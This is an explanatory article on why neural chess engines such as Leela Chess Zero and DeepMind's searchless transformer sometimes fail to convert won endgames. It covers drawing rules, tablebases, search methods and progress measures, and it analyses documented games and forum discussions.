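# Why neural chess engines sometimes fail to finish won games

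## Won positions, drawing rules and the engines concerned

The strongest chess engines, which are programs that play and analyse chess, now evaluate positions with a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that a computer has tuned on a very large set of examples. Some of these engines can reach a completely winning position and then fail to win it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Their program, playing White against a human, could force checkmate in three moves. It gave a different check, which forced mate in five, and nothing in its design guaranteed that its next move would continue that sequence.

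An engine can correctly evaluate its position as won on every move and still draw the game. A move that leads to mate in five preserves the win, so a chess teacher would hardly mark it as an error, but a player can make such moves one after another and never deliver mate. This can end in a draw because of the rules that end a game without a winner and the way an engine uses its evaluations to choose moves.

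### Won positions and the drawing rules

A won position is one from which one side can force checkmate against any defence, within the drawing rules. Conversion means finding and playing the moves that turn a won position into an actual win. Shuffling means playing moves that keep the win available but bring it no closer.

Chess players usually count a move by White and the reply by Black together as one move. Programmers count in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. A mate in five takes nine plies, five by the winner and four by the opponent.

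Two rules in FIDE's *Article 9*, the section of the international chess federation's laws on draws, limit shuffling. The first, threefold repetition, lets a player claim a draw on their turn if the same position has just appeared for the third time, or if their intended move will make it do so. The three appearances need not be consecutive. Two positions count as the same if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares and both players have the same possible moves. For example, if White moves a rook away and back while Black does the same with the king, the starting position returns after four plies and appears for the third time after eight.

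The fifty-move rule allows a player to claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Any capture or pawn move resets the count to zero. It also prevents any earlier position from recurring, because captured pieces do not return and pawns cannot move backward. A player who only moves pieces around therefore risks a draw under both the fifty-move rule and the repetition rule.

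Both rules require a claim, which the losing player has good reason to make. If nobody claims, the game is drawn automatically when a position appears for the fifth time, or after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, unless the last move gives checkmate.

The fifty-move limit is a convention. According to *The Saving 75-move rule* (Hashemi, 2023), Ruy López introduced it in a 1561 book, Pietro Carrera later thought twenty-four moves was right, and La Bourdonnais argued for sixty. The rule was meant to stop a player from continuing forever in a position that cannot be won, but it also applies to a player who has a won position and makes no progress.

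Whether an engine can steer clear of these draws depends partly on what it receives as input. A common format is FEN, short for Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a single line of text that describes a single position. *PGN-Standard*, the document that specifies it, includes this example:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 5 39`

The first group of characters lists the board row by row from Black's side, with digits for runs of empty squares and capital letters for White's pieces. Here it describes two kings on their home squares and a white pawn in front of White's king. The "w" means White is to move. The two dashes mean that neither side can castle and that no pawn has just advanced two squares, so the special capture called en passant is not possible. The 5 is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, and the 39 is the current move number.

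The 5 is the fifty-move counter, so a program that reads only a FEN can still tell how far away that draw is. But a FEN does not record earlier positions, so the program cannot tell whether a position has occurred for the first time or the third, when the opponent can claim a draw.

### Endgame tablebases

Showing that an engine failed to convert a won position requires knowing that the position was won. Nobody has solved chess as a whole, so for most positions the best available evidence is a strong engine's evaluation. When few pieces remain, an endgame tablebase provides better evidence. It is a database holding the exact result, and often a distance to a goal, for every position with few pieces. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* compares it to a dictionary, since a program looks up the answer instead of calculating it. The freely available Syzygy tablebases cover endgames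 with up to seven pieces, including kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, gives the number of distinct legal positions with exactly seven pieces as 423,836,835,667,331.

The simplest tablebases store only the result of each position, abbreviated WDL for win, draw or loss. The Syzygy tables add two intermediate grades to account for the fifty-move rule. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual of the widely used programming library python-chess, uses the term "cursed win" for a position in which one side could force mate if the fifty-move rule did not let the other side draw first. The most extreme seven-piece example that revoof mentions needs 1,034 plies of accurate play before White can make a winning capture, more than ten times what the rule permits. A cursed win is therefore not a won position in the sense defined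 above.

Some tablebases also store the depth to mate, or DTM. Haque, Wei and Müller define it in *On the Road to Perfection?* as the number of plies to the end of the game when the winning side wins as fast as it can and the losing side holds out as long as it can. A position with a DTM of 9 is a mate in five.

The Syzygy tables store a different distance, DTZ ("distance to zeroing"). It counts the plies until the winning side can either give mate or force a capture or pawn move that resets the fifty-move counter and keeps the win. The recommended move can look odd because it may win a pawn when a quicker mate was available. According to the python-chess manual, a player who always follows the DTZ values will still win every won position, because each phase of the game makes progress while preserving the win.

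In an example from the same manual, White has king, bishop and knight against Black's bare king, and Black is to move. The WDL table records only the result, a loss for Black, and would give the same entry if mate were two moves away. The DTZ table gives a distance of 53 plies, or possibly 54, because the tables round some values. White has nothing to capture and no pawn to push, so here the count runs to mate. That is about 27 moves by each side, which leaves White a little over twenty moves to spare under the fifty-move rule. In revoof's account, an engine uses the WDL tables to decide which endgames to aim for and needs the DTZ tables to finish the complicated ones reliably.

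### Value, action-value and policy

Outside the reach of tablebases an engine has to estimate. Its estimate of the expected result from a position is the value of that position, and different projects express it on different scales. Stockfish, the engine that DeepMind's program imitates, traditionally gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues turned these into a win percentage with a formula that Lichess publishes:

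win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position is 50% on this scale, an advantage of one pawn is about 59%, and an advantage of ten pawns is about 97.5%. The scale doesn't represent draws separately, so a certain draw and a sharp position that either side may win can both be rated 50%.

Leela Chess Zero, the other main engine here, estimates the probabilities of a win (W), a draw and a loss (L). Its search needs a single number, so the program combines them. The simplest formula in Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* is Q = W − L, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the network gives a position a 90% chance of a win and a 10% chance of a draw, Q is 0.9.

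An action-value is the value of playing a particular move in a position. A position has one value and one action-value for each legal move, about thirty on average. A policy ranks or chooses moves. It can be a rule based on values, such as "play the move with the highest action-value", or a direct output of a network. For example, Leela's network assigns every legal move a probability of being played, and the project calls this output the policy.

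### Three ways of choosing a move

Stockfish chooses its moves with a search based on minimax, which its FAQ describes as something chess players do all the time. The program tries each of its moves, then each reply, down to some number of plies, and evaluates the positions at the end with a small neural network. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and chooses the move that does best against the best replies. It repeats the search one ply deeper each time for as long as time allows. A search of this kind finds a mate in five at depth nine.

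An engine soon finds it impossible to search every possible move, since the starting position already offers twenty and later positions usually offer more. Even at millions of positions per second, such a search would stall at a depth of about eight to ten plies. Stockfish therefore discards most branches and searches further down the ones that seem important, such as those with checks. As a result, it sometimes misses a short mate until it has reached a high depth. When it finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to that mate instead of a centipawn score, so its output distinguishes a mate in three from a mate in five. It also keeps searching for the shortest mate in positions that a tablebase already lists as won, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. DeepMind used version 16 of the engine; the project has since released Stockfish 19.

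Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0 for short) searches differently. Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's authors, began the open-source project as a chess adaptation of the Go program Leela Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. It was modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's network learned the same way, starting with random moves, on computers that volunteers lend to the project.

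Its search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The program keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at the root. For each position in the tree it records the number of visits so far, N, and the average value of everything found beneath it, Q. A visit starts at the root and goes down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

U = c × P × √(visits to the parent position) / (1 + N)

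P is the probability that the network's policy gives to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is a bonus for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more. When the visit reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, unless the game is over there, in which case the program uses the result under the rules of chess. The program then carries the value back up to the root, updating N and Q at each step. After a certain number of visits, it plays the move that has been visited most. The basic form of MCTS averages over all the lines it has looked at, whereas minimax passes only the value of the best line up the tree.

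Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* lists a third network output besides value and policy, an estimate of how many moves remain in the game. The developers added this "moves-left head" after people had noticed Leela shuffling in won endgames. Unlike a FEN, Leela's input also includes earlier positions. It largely follows the AlphaZero format, in which the network receives the current position and those of the previous seven plies.

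The remaining way is to leave out the search altogether. Leela has two such modes. In one, it plays the move to which the policy gives the highest probability. In the other, it evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value. DeepMind's program is designed to play without search. Its network was distilled from Stockfish, which means it was trained to predict, directly from a position, the scores that Stockfish's search had produced. Ruoss and colleagues used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained them on about 15 billion action-values from Stockfish 16, which had 50 milliseconds to calculate each one.

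For each legal move, the program gives the network that move and the FEN of the position, and the network returns a predicted action-value. The program plays the move with the highest prediction. It does not examine the opponent's replies, and it keeps no record of its previous move or why it chose it, so each turn starts from the FEN alone.

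## Theory of why a correct winning estimate does not by itself win

A program that always plays its highest-valued move can fail to win even when all its values are correct. The ending of king and rook against a bare king is small enough to prove this. White, the side with the rook, can force a win from every legal position with White to move, and never needs more than sixteen moves. Black can escape only by capturing the rook or by stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check.

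### Staying among won positions

Suppose White has a perfect evaluation, which gives 1 to every won position and 0 to every drawn one. White has a king on g1 and a rook on a4, Black has only a king on e6, and it is White's move (letters label the columns from left to right, and digits number the rows from White's side). None of White's 19 legal moves loses the rook or gives stalemate, so all 19 have an action-value of 1.

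White moves the rook to b4, and Black's king steps to d6. White's rook goes back to a4, which again has the value 1, and Black's king returns to e6. After a second round of the same moves, Black can claim a draw.

Always playing a highest-valued move, as White did, guarantees only that each won position leads to another won position. Play can loop among these positions, so White may never reach checkmate. *On Numbers and Endgames*, a mathematical article on chess endings, treats the repetition and fifty-move rules as an imperfect approximation to a more basic principle, that infinite play is a draw.

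If there were no drawing rules, breaking ties at random would eventually lead to mate, because a player who picks at random among the winning moves will sooner or later pick sixteen good ones in a row. However, White can have up to 22 moves in this ending, so this argument guarantees only about a one in 3 × 10²¹ chance of mate in any given stretch of sixteen moves. The real chance is far higher because many different routes lead to mate, but the argument does not show that mate will come within fifty moves.

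All this assumes that the evaluation depends only on the pieces and whose turn it is. An evaluation that also took exact account of the fifty-move counter and every earlier position would be enough to win. With such values, White could waste about 34 moves in the rook ending, but after that only moves that still allowed mate in time would keep the value 1, and White would have to play them. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, calls a strategy correct if it always achieves at least the result that the starting position is worth. A player who delays in this way meets that standard. An engine with learned, approximate values is not guaranteed to, because it would have to detect the exact move at which further delay gives up the win.

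### Progress measures

White needs a second number that puts the won positions in order. A progress measure gives every won position a whole number, with 0 for checkmate. It must satisfy two conditions:

- If White is to move, at least one legal move leads to a position with a lower number.
- If Black is to move, every legal move leads to a position with a lower number.

White then always plays a move that lowers the number. No position can repeat, because its number would have to be lower the second time. Whole numbers cannot fall forever, so the number eventually reaches 0, which is mate.

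Depth to mate, or DTM, satisfies both conditions. Niblett constructs such distances in layers, working backwards from a goal. If the goal is checkmate, the first layer holds the checkmates. The next holds the positions from which White can move into the first, and the one after that holds the positions in which every Black move leads into an existing layer. This continues until a new layer is empty, and a position's layer number is its distance in plies. The highest DTM in the rook ending is 31 plies, so a player who lowers it on every move mates within sixteen moves.

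In the loop above, each of Black's two king moves lowered the DTM by at least one ply, as any move from a lost position does. The position then repeated, so White's two rook moves must together have raised the DTM by at least two plies, although the values did not drop.

A progress measure does not have to be the distance to mate, or even an ordinary number. *Infinite chess*, a paper about chess on an endless board, considers positions in which White can force mate but cannot set a limit in advance on the number of moves needed. It assigns these positions ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The argument still holds because a decreasing sequence of ordinals must also end. On a normal board, the fifty-move rule can make distance to mate the wrong measure to follow. In some long endings, the quickest mate may need more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, while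 a slower route stays within the limit.

### Winning without repeating a position

The rook ending has a convenient progress measure, but it isn't obvious that every won position in chess can be won without repetition. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) traces the question to Ernst Zermelo, who claimed in 1913 that a player with a won position never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He reasoned that if a position occurred twice on the way to a win, the player could have done the first time what worked the second time. Dénes Kőnig objected that this assumes the opponent would also reply the same way. László Kalmár soon filled this gap in the argument by proving, for a very general class of games, that a player who can force a win can do so without any position appearing twice.

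Applying Kalmár's theorem to chess raises the question of what counts as a position. The theorem applies to the complete situation, including everything that affects future play. The fifty-move counter is part of that situation, but the repetition rule ignores it. The same arrangement of pieces with the counter at 20 and later at 24 is therefore two different situations under the theorem but one repeated position under the repetition rule. *Backward Induction and the Game-Theoretic Analysis of Chess* (Ewerhart, 2002) addresses part of this problem. According to *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026), Ewerhart showed that chess under the official rules of the time, which allowed endless games, has the same theoretical result as a finite version in which the third occurrence of a position is a draw. He also defined an enlarged position that includes the information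 needed to apply both drawing rules.

Seven's paper, dated 21 September 2026, proves the stronger statement that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position in the arbiter's sense. The proof starts from the fact that a player who can win a position P with the fifty-move counter at h can also win it at any lower count with the same moves, because the fifty-move limit is then further away. So each won position P has a highest count at which it is still won, which Seven calls H(P).

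The winning side now plays as if the counter already stood at H(P), choosing a move that wins even then. If this move, or the opponent's reply, leads to a position Q without a capture or pawn move, Q must still be won with the counter at H(P) + 1, so H(Q) is greater than H(P). H therefore rises with every such ply. A sequence that returns to an earlier position cannot contain a capture or pawn move, so the same position would need a higher H the second time. No position can therefore repeat. Since chess has a finite number of positions, the game must end, and the strategy never allows it to end in a draw.

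H is an inverted progress measure. In the rook ending it is roughly 100 minus the distance to mate (DTM), so H rises as DTM falls. Seven concludes that chess would have the same theoretical result without any repetition rule, or with an automatic draw at the second occurrence of a position. The argument works for any move limit in place of fifty, although changing the limit can change which positions are won.

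The winning move in Seven's strategy depends only on P. Schwalbe and Walker describe the same distinction in Kalmár's work, between strategies that use only the current position and strategies that use the whole game. Kalmár showed that the first kind is enough to win any won position, so a fixed table with one move for each position could convert them all. DeepMind's program has no memory, but that alone doesn't force it to shuffle.

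The table guarantees the win only if the player has followed it from the start. Suppose White in the rook ending has already shuffled until several positions have occurred twice, and only now begins to play from the table. White will not repeat any position while following it, but the route to mate may pass through one of the old ones. That would be the third occurrence, and Black could claim the draw. To avoid this, White has to know which positions have already occurred, which a FEN does not record, and take a different route if necessary.

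### What extra moves cost

A player can take a long time to win without harm if they never spoil the win or run into the drawing rules. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, OliverBr and other users (2020) discussed whether Leela's slow wins mattered. One participant, MOBMAT, saw little difference between a mate in 10 and a mate in 30 in a tournament game, provided the engine plays the line correctly. Another, carldaman, agreed that both count the same but thought winning quickly was a matter of efficiency as well as taste.

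Delaying a win is risky because the engine may not play correctly on every extra move. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance on each move of throwing away the win. Over ten extra moves, it would throw away about 5% of its wins (1 − 0.995¹⁰), and over a hundred, about 39%. Ruoss and colleagues give this accumulation of small risks as a reason their program might draw or even lose a game it was winning.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same on every move, that errors are independent and that the opponent never makes a mistake that restores the win. Real endings don't fit these assumptions exactly. For example, there are few ways to spoil king and rook against king, but more when a queen has to stop a pawn that is about to promote. The result is also very sensitive to the error rate. At 0.05% per move, a hundred extra moves reduce the chance of winning by only about 5%. A strong engine may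 therefore shuffle its pieces for a long time at little risk, until the fifty-move limit comes near.

### Distance scores, discounting and tests for progress

Minimax engines such as Stockfish handle this by subtracting the distance to mate from the mate's score. If the program scores a mate as 32,000 minus the number of plies needed to reach it, a mate in three gets 31,995 and a mate in five gets 31,991. Any mate outranks any ordinary advantage, and a quicker mate outranks a slower one. Preferring the quicker mate adds no risk, because the engine uses these scores only for mates its search has found. However, the score does not reflect the distance to mate until the search reaches one, which in the rook ending can be 31 plies away.

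Discounting applies the preference for faster wins to every position. The program multiplies the value of a win by a fixed factor for each move the win takes. With a factor of 0.99, a certain mate in three is worth 0.99³, or 0.970, and a certain mate in five is worth 0.951. The two mates no longer tie, so a player that picks the highest value chooses the quicker one.

However, discounting can also make a player prefer a fast but risky win to a slow but certain one. Suppose one move gives a 60% chance of mate in five and otherwise a draw, and another leads to a certain mate in 60. With a discount of 0.99 per move, the first is worth 0.6 × 0.99⁵, or 0.571, and the second is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.547. The player therefore chooses the first move and draws 40% of the games it could have won with certainty.

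Whether that is foolish depends on how reliable the player is. If each extra move carries a fixed risk of spoiling the win, the chance of winning is found by multiplying by the chance of surviving one move, once for each move. A factor of 0.99 is right for a player who goes wrong once in a hundred moves, and for that player a mate in 60 is far from certain. For a player with the 0.5% error rate used above, the right factor is 0.995. The gamble is then worth 0.585 and the slow win 0.740, so the player should choose the slow win.

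A factor closer to 1 reduces the haste but also shrinks the difference in value between faster and slower wins. At 0.999, a mate in three is worth 0.997 and a mate in five 0.995, so a network with errors larger than 0.002 will often rank them in the wrong order. An engine can avoid this by comparing winning chances first and using game length only to separate nearly equal moves, though its developers must then decide what counts as nearly equal. The small bonus from Leela's moves-left head is meant to do roughly this.

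The oldest of these remedies is an explicit test for progress. Huberman's Stanford thesis, *A Program to Play Chess End Games* (1968), describes a program for three endings against a bare king: king and rook, king and two bishops, and king, bishop and knight. Huberman is better known as Barbara Liskov, and John McCarthy supervised the work, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Huberman*. The program had two functions, *better* and *worse*, which compared a later position with the one it started from. Huberman wrote them by translating advice from chess textbooks. One textbook principle, for example, is to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, so a position might count as better if the king is confined there.

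On each turn the program first looked at the positions one move away. If it found one that was better and not worse, it played the move that led there. Otherwise it searched further, discarding lines that led to disasters such as stalemate, until it had an answer to every defence that ended in a better position. It played those moves, then searched again from the position it had reached, and continued this way until mate. The program therefore kept a plan from one turn to the next, at least until it had made some progress.

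Huberman points out that rules recognizing only checkmate are not enough, because the program must be able to find each improvement with a search of reasonable size. An evaluation that gives 1 to every won position has the same problem, since it gives the program nothing to aim at before mate. Under suitable conditions on the two functions, Huberman proved informally that the program reaches mate from any starting position White can win.

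Such tests are hard to write by hand. Niblett mentions Zuidema, who reported in 1974 that even king and rook against king had been very difficult to program correctly. Niblett also checked a set of rules for the side with the knight in the harder ending of rook against knight. Ivan Bratko had already revised these rules once because of errors, but they still contained mistakes. A complete game of chess would need far more rules, which is one reason to let a network learn its evaluations.

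### Why more search may return the same move

Leela's selection rule can keep it from finding its way out of a loop, even though it looks ahead. The rule, called PUCT, adds a bonus U to each move's average value Q. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it.

Suppose every move wins and therefore has the same Q. The search then chooses between moves by U alone. Each visit to a move lowers its U, so the search keeps switching to the move with the highest U, and over time these bonuses level out. When they are equal, P / (1 + N) is the same for every move, so the number of visits is almost exactly proportional to P. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a search of 800 visits gives them about 400, 240 and 160. The engine plays the most visited move, which is the one the policy gave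 the highest probability before the search began.

Small differences in Q may not change this. With the same three moves, an exploration constant c of 2 and fixed values, the move with probability 0.3 needs a Q about 0.034 higher than the others to overtake the favourite within 800 visits. More search helps, but the required lead shrinks only with the square root of the number of visits, so increasing the visits a hundredfold to 80,000 reduces it tenfold, to about 0.0034.

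Under plain averaging, even finding a mate may not be enough to make the engine play it. If the network rates every won position at 0.97, a mate with the value 1 can raise a move's Q by at most 0.03, which is less than the lead needed at 800 visits. The rise is usually much smaller, because the search averages the mating line with all the others it tried after the same move. Ten mates in 400 visits would raise Q by less than 0.001. An engine can avoid this with a separate rule that marks a forced mate as proven and plays it regardless of the visit counts.

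Search can also detect draws. If an engine has a record of the earlier positions, it will find that a certain move allows a third repetition, give that line a value of 0 and choose another move. This stops the engine from completing the loop, but the other winning moves are still tied, and the policy again determines which one the engine plays.

### Four possible causes

An engine may shuffle in a won position because its objective, the quantity it maximizes when choosing a move, does not depend on how long the game lasts. In that case better estimates will not help, since even perfect ones rate all winning moves equally. Adding a term for game length to the choice of move should shorten the wins without changing the value estimates. An engine that learns from the results of its own games is a partial exception. It sometimes fails to win when it plays slowly from a won position, so slow play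 has a slightly lower average value, which gives the engine a weak preference for speed. This preference should fade as the engine gets stronger and fails to finish fewer won games.

The fault may instead lie in the labels, the target values used in training. DeepMind's program learned from an engine that can distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, but both were labeled 100%. Converting evaluations to win percentages also leaves little difference between large advantages, since a lead of twenty pawns becomes 99.94% and a lead of thirty becomes 99.998%. If this is the cause, the same network with the same way of choosing moves should finish games more quickly after training on labels that preserve the distance to mate. The gain should be greatest in positions where the engine found a mate in the time it had. Where it found only a large advantage, new labels for mates would have little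 direct effect.

An engine without the game history should draw some won games by repetition. Giving it the earlier positions, or adding a simple check that forbids a third occurrence, should prevent many of these draws, but may not make it win any sooner. Three pieces can stand on the board in up to 249,984 ways, so White in the rook ending can easily play fifty aimless moves without repeating a position. If history were the only thing missing, restoring it would produce normal wins. If the engine also lacks a measure of progress, some of the repetition draws should become draws under the fifty-move rule.

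If engines shuffle because they search too little, the same network should convert won games more often with more visits, and almost always when the mate is short enough for the search to prove. Extra visits should help much less when mate is far away. An engine that still shuffles when its search includes a short forced mate must have some other defect, such as a move-selection rule that doesn't prioritize proven mates.

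These causes can occur together, so a remedy that changes several things at once will not show which one mattered. For instance, letting Stockfish choose among a network's winning moves adds both search and a preference for shorter mates. DeepMind's program had no search, no access to earlier positions and no mate distances in its labels, so any of these gaps could have contributed to its failures. Leela, however, had both search and the recent positions when people noticed it shuffling, so a complete lack of either cannot explain the shuffling.

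## Observed games of Leela Chess Zero shuffling in won endgames

In the spring of 2018, when Leela's networks were still small and had trained for only a few months, users began to complain about how it finished its games. On 23 March, Joseph Ellis (2018) reported in *Missing Mates*, a thread on the project's discussion group, that the program often misjudged mates in two or three moves. Four days later he found that part of the problem came from his own change to the code, which had stopped Leela from detecting mates in his test games. The unmodified program had a milder form of the problem. Ellis collected 13 positions with a mate in one and checked whether each new network's evaluation picked out the mate. Network 101 missed two, and the later networks 118 and 131 missed three.

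Another participant, Balthazar Beutelwolf, gave the first clear description of shuffling on 9 April, after letting network 103 play some weaker engines. In the game he described, Leela played like a strong amateur until about move 50, then took "ages" to win, missing a mate in three in almost every position and several mates in two. The next day he reported that network 117 had been three pieces ahead in an endgame against Stockfish, which was playing at a reduced level on Lichess, and had drawn by repetition.

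### A win in 192 moves

OliverBr, who writes his own chess engine, posted a complete game in which Leela, as White, checkmated Stockfish 11 on move 192, though he considered the game won from move 40. He ran it on 8 May 2020 with Leela version 0.24.1, at forty moves in three minutes, on a laptop with an external graphics card. He doesn't name the network.

By move 55 Leela had a knight and three pawns against a bishop. For the next 17 moves it moved only the knight and the king, and the knight visited a2, c1 and twice e1, all far from anything useful. On move 107 it pushed a pawn to a square where the bishop could take it for nothing. By move 128 Black had only a king, Leela's last pawn was one step from promotion, and Stockfish calculated that it would be mated in seven moves. Leela made six more moves with its king and knight before promoting, and then chose a rook instead of a queen. On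 move 143 the rook left the file on which it was protecting the knight, and Black's king took the knight. This was the position:

`6K1/8/8/4k3/8/8/8/R7 w - - 0 144`

It is the ending of king and rook against king, which White can always win within sixteen moves. Both programs recorded a score after each move. Leela's score is in pawns, and Stockfish's is the number of moves until mate:

| Moves since the last capture | White's move | Leela's score | Mate found by Stockfish |
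|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144. Ra2 | +69.56 | 21 |
| 10 | 153. Kc7 | +27.75 | 14 |
| 20 | 163. Ka5 | +16.00 | 14 |
| 30 | 173. Rb8 | +12.18 | 14 |
| 40 | 183. Ke4 | +6.95 | 8 |
| 43 | 186. Re1 | +128.00 | 5 |

(Stockfish's first figure is too high, because it had not yet found the shortest mate.)

Leela's king walked from g8 down to c2 and back up to b8 instead of helping the rook drive the enemy king to the edge. From move 146 to move 176, the mate Stockfish found stayed between 12 and 15 moves away. Leela then played well and gave mate sixteen moves later, on the 97th ply since the last capture, three plies before Black could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule.

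The game closely matches the earlier example of a player guided only by values that include the fifty-move counter. That player could waste about 34 moves in this ending, and Leela wasted 33. Leela's score also fell steadily as the counter rose. Its pawn score is converted from its expected result, so the fall shows that it was giving increasing weight to a draw. At that stage, a move that brings mate nearer has a visibly higher value than one that doesn't.

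The counter may also explain why Leela gave away the knight. Its score had fallen from +92 at the promotion to +41 eight moves later. Black's capture reset the counter, and on the next move the score was back at +70. If the rook is enough to win, losing the knight doesn't lower the expected result, and resetting the counter raises it slightly. One game isn't enough to establish this explanation, but the explanation would account for OliverBr's general complaint that Leela "sacrifices pieces for nothing" in won endings.

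He also wrote that Leela plays well only when the fifty-move limit is near. That fits the rook ending but not the rest of the game, where the limit was never close and Leela still eventually pushed its pawns, though slowly and with detours.

The early networks could not have sped up in this way. In the summer of 2018, the Leela Chess Zero blog announced that the fifty-move counter had been in the wrong place in the training data, so the networks had learned without it. The search still applied the rule, but it could find the draw only when the limit was within the lines it examined.

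### Draws from positions that may have been won

A slow win is easy to document because the game ends in mate. A claim that Leela threw away a win requires proof that its position was won, and many complaints lack that proof. In September 2018, Leela drew with the engine Pedone in a chess.com computer tournament. Muxecoid, a user in the thread that OliverBr later joined, wrote that any proper modern engine would have won the endgame. Another user looked up the position after move 81 in a tablebase and found that it was a draw. Muxecoid replied that he had meant an earlier position, before an exchange of pieces, but nobody showed that the earlier position was won.

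The reports about T60, the series of networks that Leela used in 2020, are even weaker evidence. A user in *Endgame analysis*, a thread on the Next Chess Move forum, warned that these networks "can throw away the win" when many moves win, but gave no game or position. Beutelwolf reported a draw with three extra pieces and named the network and the opponent, but did not post the moves.

According to Leela Chess Zero's own blog, Leela sometimes failed to convert a winning position because it ran into perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the stronger side cannot escape. This differs from shuffling because a position in which the opponent can force perpetual check is already a draw, so Leela must have given up the win with an earlier move. Aimless play gives an engine more chances to make such a move, but an engine can also make one while playing for a win.

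### How tablebases made matters worse

In April 2018, jkiliani suggested in the *Missing Mates* thread that Leela would find the quickest mates if its search looked up endgames in a tablebase and used the result (win, draw or loss) instead of the network's estimate. Jörg Oster objected that this would work only with tables that store the distance to mate, and Leela's developers soon had evidence that he was right.

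Version 0.17.0, released in August 2018, could read the Syzygy tables that give the result of a position but not those that give a distance, and it could use them only for positions immediately after a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes how this led Leela to sacrifice pieces. If Leela gave a seven-piece position a 99% chance of winning but could give up a piece to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as won, the search preferred the sacrifice because the listed win counted as 100%.

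After the capture, the tables don't show Leela which quiet moves keep the win, and without the extra piece the win may be much harder to find. According to the developers, it was "not rare" for Leela to draw or lose such games that it would have won or drawn without tablebases. They considered asking the organisers of the chess.com tournament to switch the tables off.

This failure depends on how the program combines two kinds of value. The table's 100% is the result with perfect play by both sides, while the network's 99% is closer to a forecast of the result Leela will get. An engine that may make mistakes after the sacrifice should not rank the table's 100% above the network's 99%.

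Leela Chess Zero *v0.18.0 rc1*, a test version released on 24 September, added support for the distance tables (DTZ), so Leela could look up quiet positions too. The first full release still had a bug in this support that, according to the release notes, could make the program draw by threefold repetition from a winning position. The developers published a fix on 2 October.

Kai Laskos, a regular tester of chess engines, measured the difference that month in *Lc0 v18 rc2 for 2080 Syzygy implementation* (Desevac and others, 2018), a thread on TalkChess. He ran Leela without tablebases against a development version of Stockfish that had them, starting from 50 six-piece positions that the tablebase lists as won. Leela won six games, drew 38 and lost six. With the corrected DTZ support, it won all 400 positions in another set against the older Stockfish 8.

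These results are the best evidence from the period that Leela failed to win won positions, because tablebases had established that the positions were won, but they don't show that shuffling was the reason. The six losses must involve mistakes, since shuffling alone can lead to a draw but not to a loss. Laskos doesn't say how many of the 38 draws came from the fifty-move rule or repetition and how many from a move that gave up the win. Six-piece endings can also be very difficult, and 50 of them are weak evidence about the endings that Leela usually reached.

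Laskos also played Leela against Arasan, a weaker engine, from ordinary openings. At one second per move, version 0.17 drew 25.5% of its games, while version 0.18.1 with tablebases drew 16.5% and won more. He concluded that the tablebases were turning some draws into wins. But each version played only 100 games, and the program had changed in other ways between them. At 0.2 seconds per move, with 500 games each, draws fell from 27.8% to 22.4%.

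In a further test starting from late endgames, most of them already won for one side, even the newer Leela scored only 45.5% against Arasan, compared with 86.8% from the opening. Laskos put the gap at 360 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess. This figure overstates the gap because each engine played both sides of every position, so two engines that played endgames perfectly would each score 50%, even if one was much stronger in the opening. But Leela's score below 50% means that Arasan played these endgames slightly better, although Leela usually beat it easily from the opening.

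Leela's play did not always look sensible even with DTZ tables. In *Leela endgame training?*, another TalkChess thread, a user complained that network 31269 played "in a completely aimless manner" in a queen ending despite having Syzygy tables. The user called the ending "K+Q vs Q" but said only three pieces were left, so it was presumably king and queen against a bare king, which a beginner learns to win in about ten moves. The user suspected a faulty tablebase implementation. A simpler possibility is that the program uses the tables only to rule out moves that spoil the win and lets its search choose among the rest. This protects the win but does not make the search prefer faster wins.

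One respondent blamed the training of this series of networks, in which the developers replaced the results of self-play games with the tablebase result once few enough pieces remained. The respondent added that Leela would shuffle for a while and then convert these endings shortly before the fifty-move limit, as it did in OliverBr's 2020 game. The explanation is plausible, because a network learns a slight preference for faster wins from its own failures to convert, and marking these positions as wins whatever happens next would remove that preference.

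### Which explanation fits the games

Users in *Missing Mates* debated the cause in April 2018. Yuri Pavlovich suspected rounding. A network calculates a raw score and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and if the raw score is large enough, the computer rounds the result to exactly 1. Several winning moves then tie even if their raw scores differ. He proposed comparing the raw scores instead. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen objected that maximizing the average raw score does not necessarily maximize the expected result, and that a checkmate would need a raw score of infinity.

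Rounding doesn't explain these observations well. Beutelwolf noticed that Leela's evaluation was slightly below 100% even in a mating position, and in OliverBr's game the score changed on almost every move, so the values were close but not equal. Their differences followed the fifty-move counter more closely than the distance to mate, and a more precise calculation would not have changed that.

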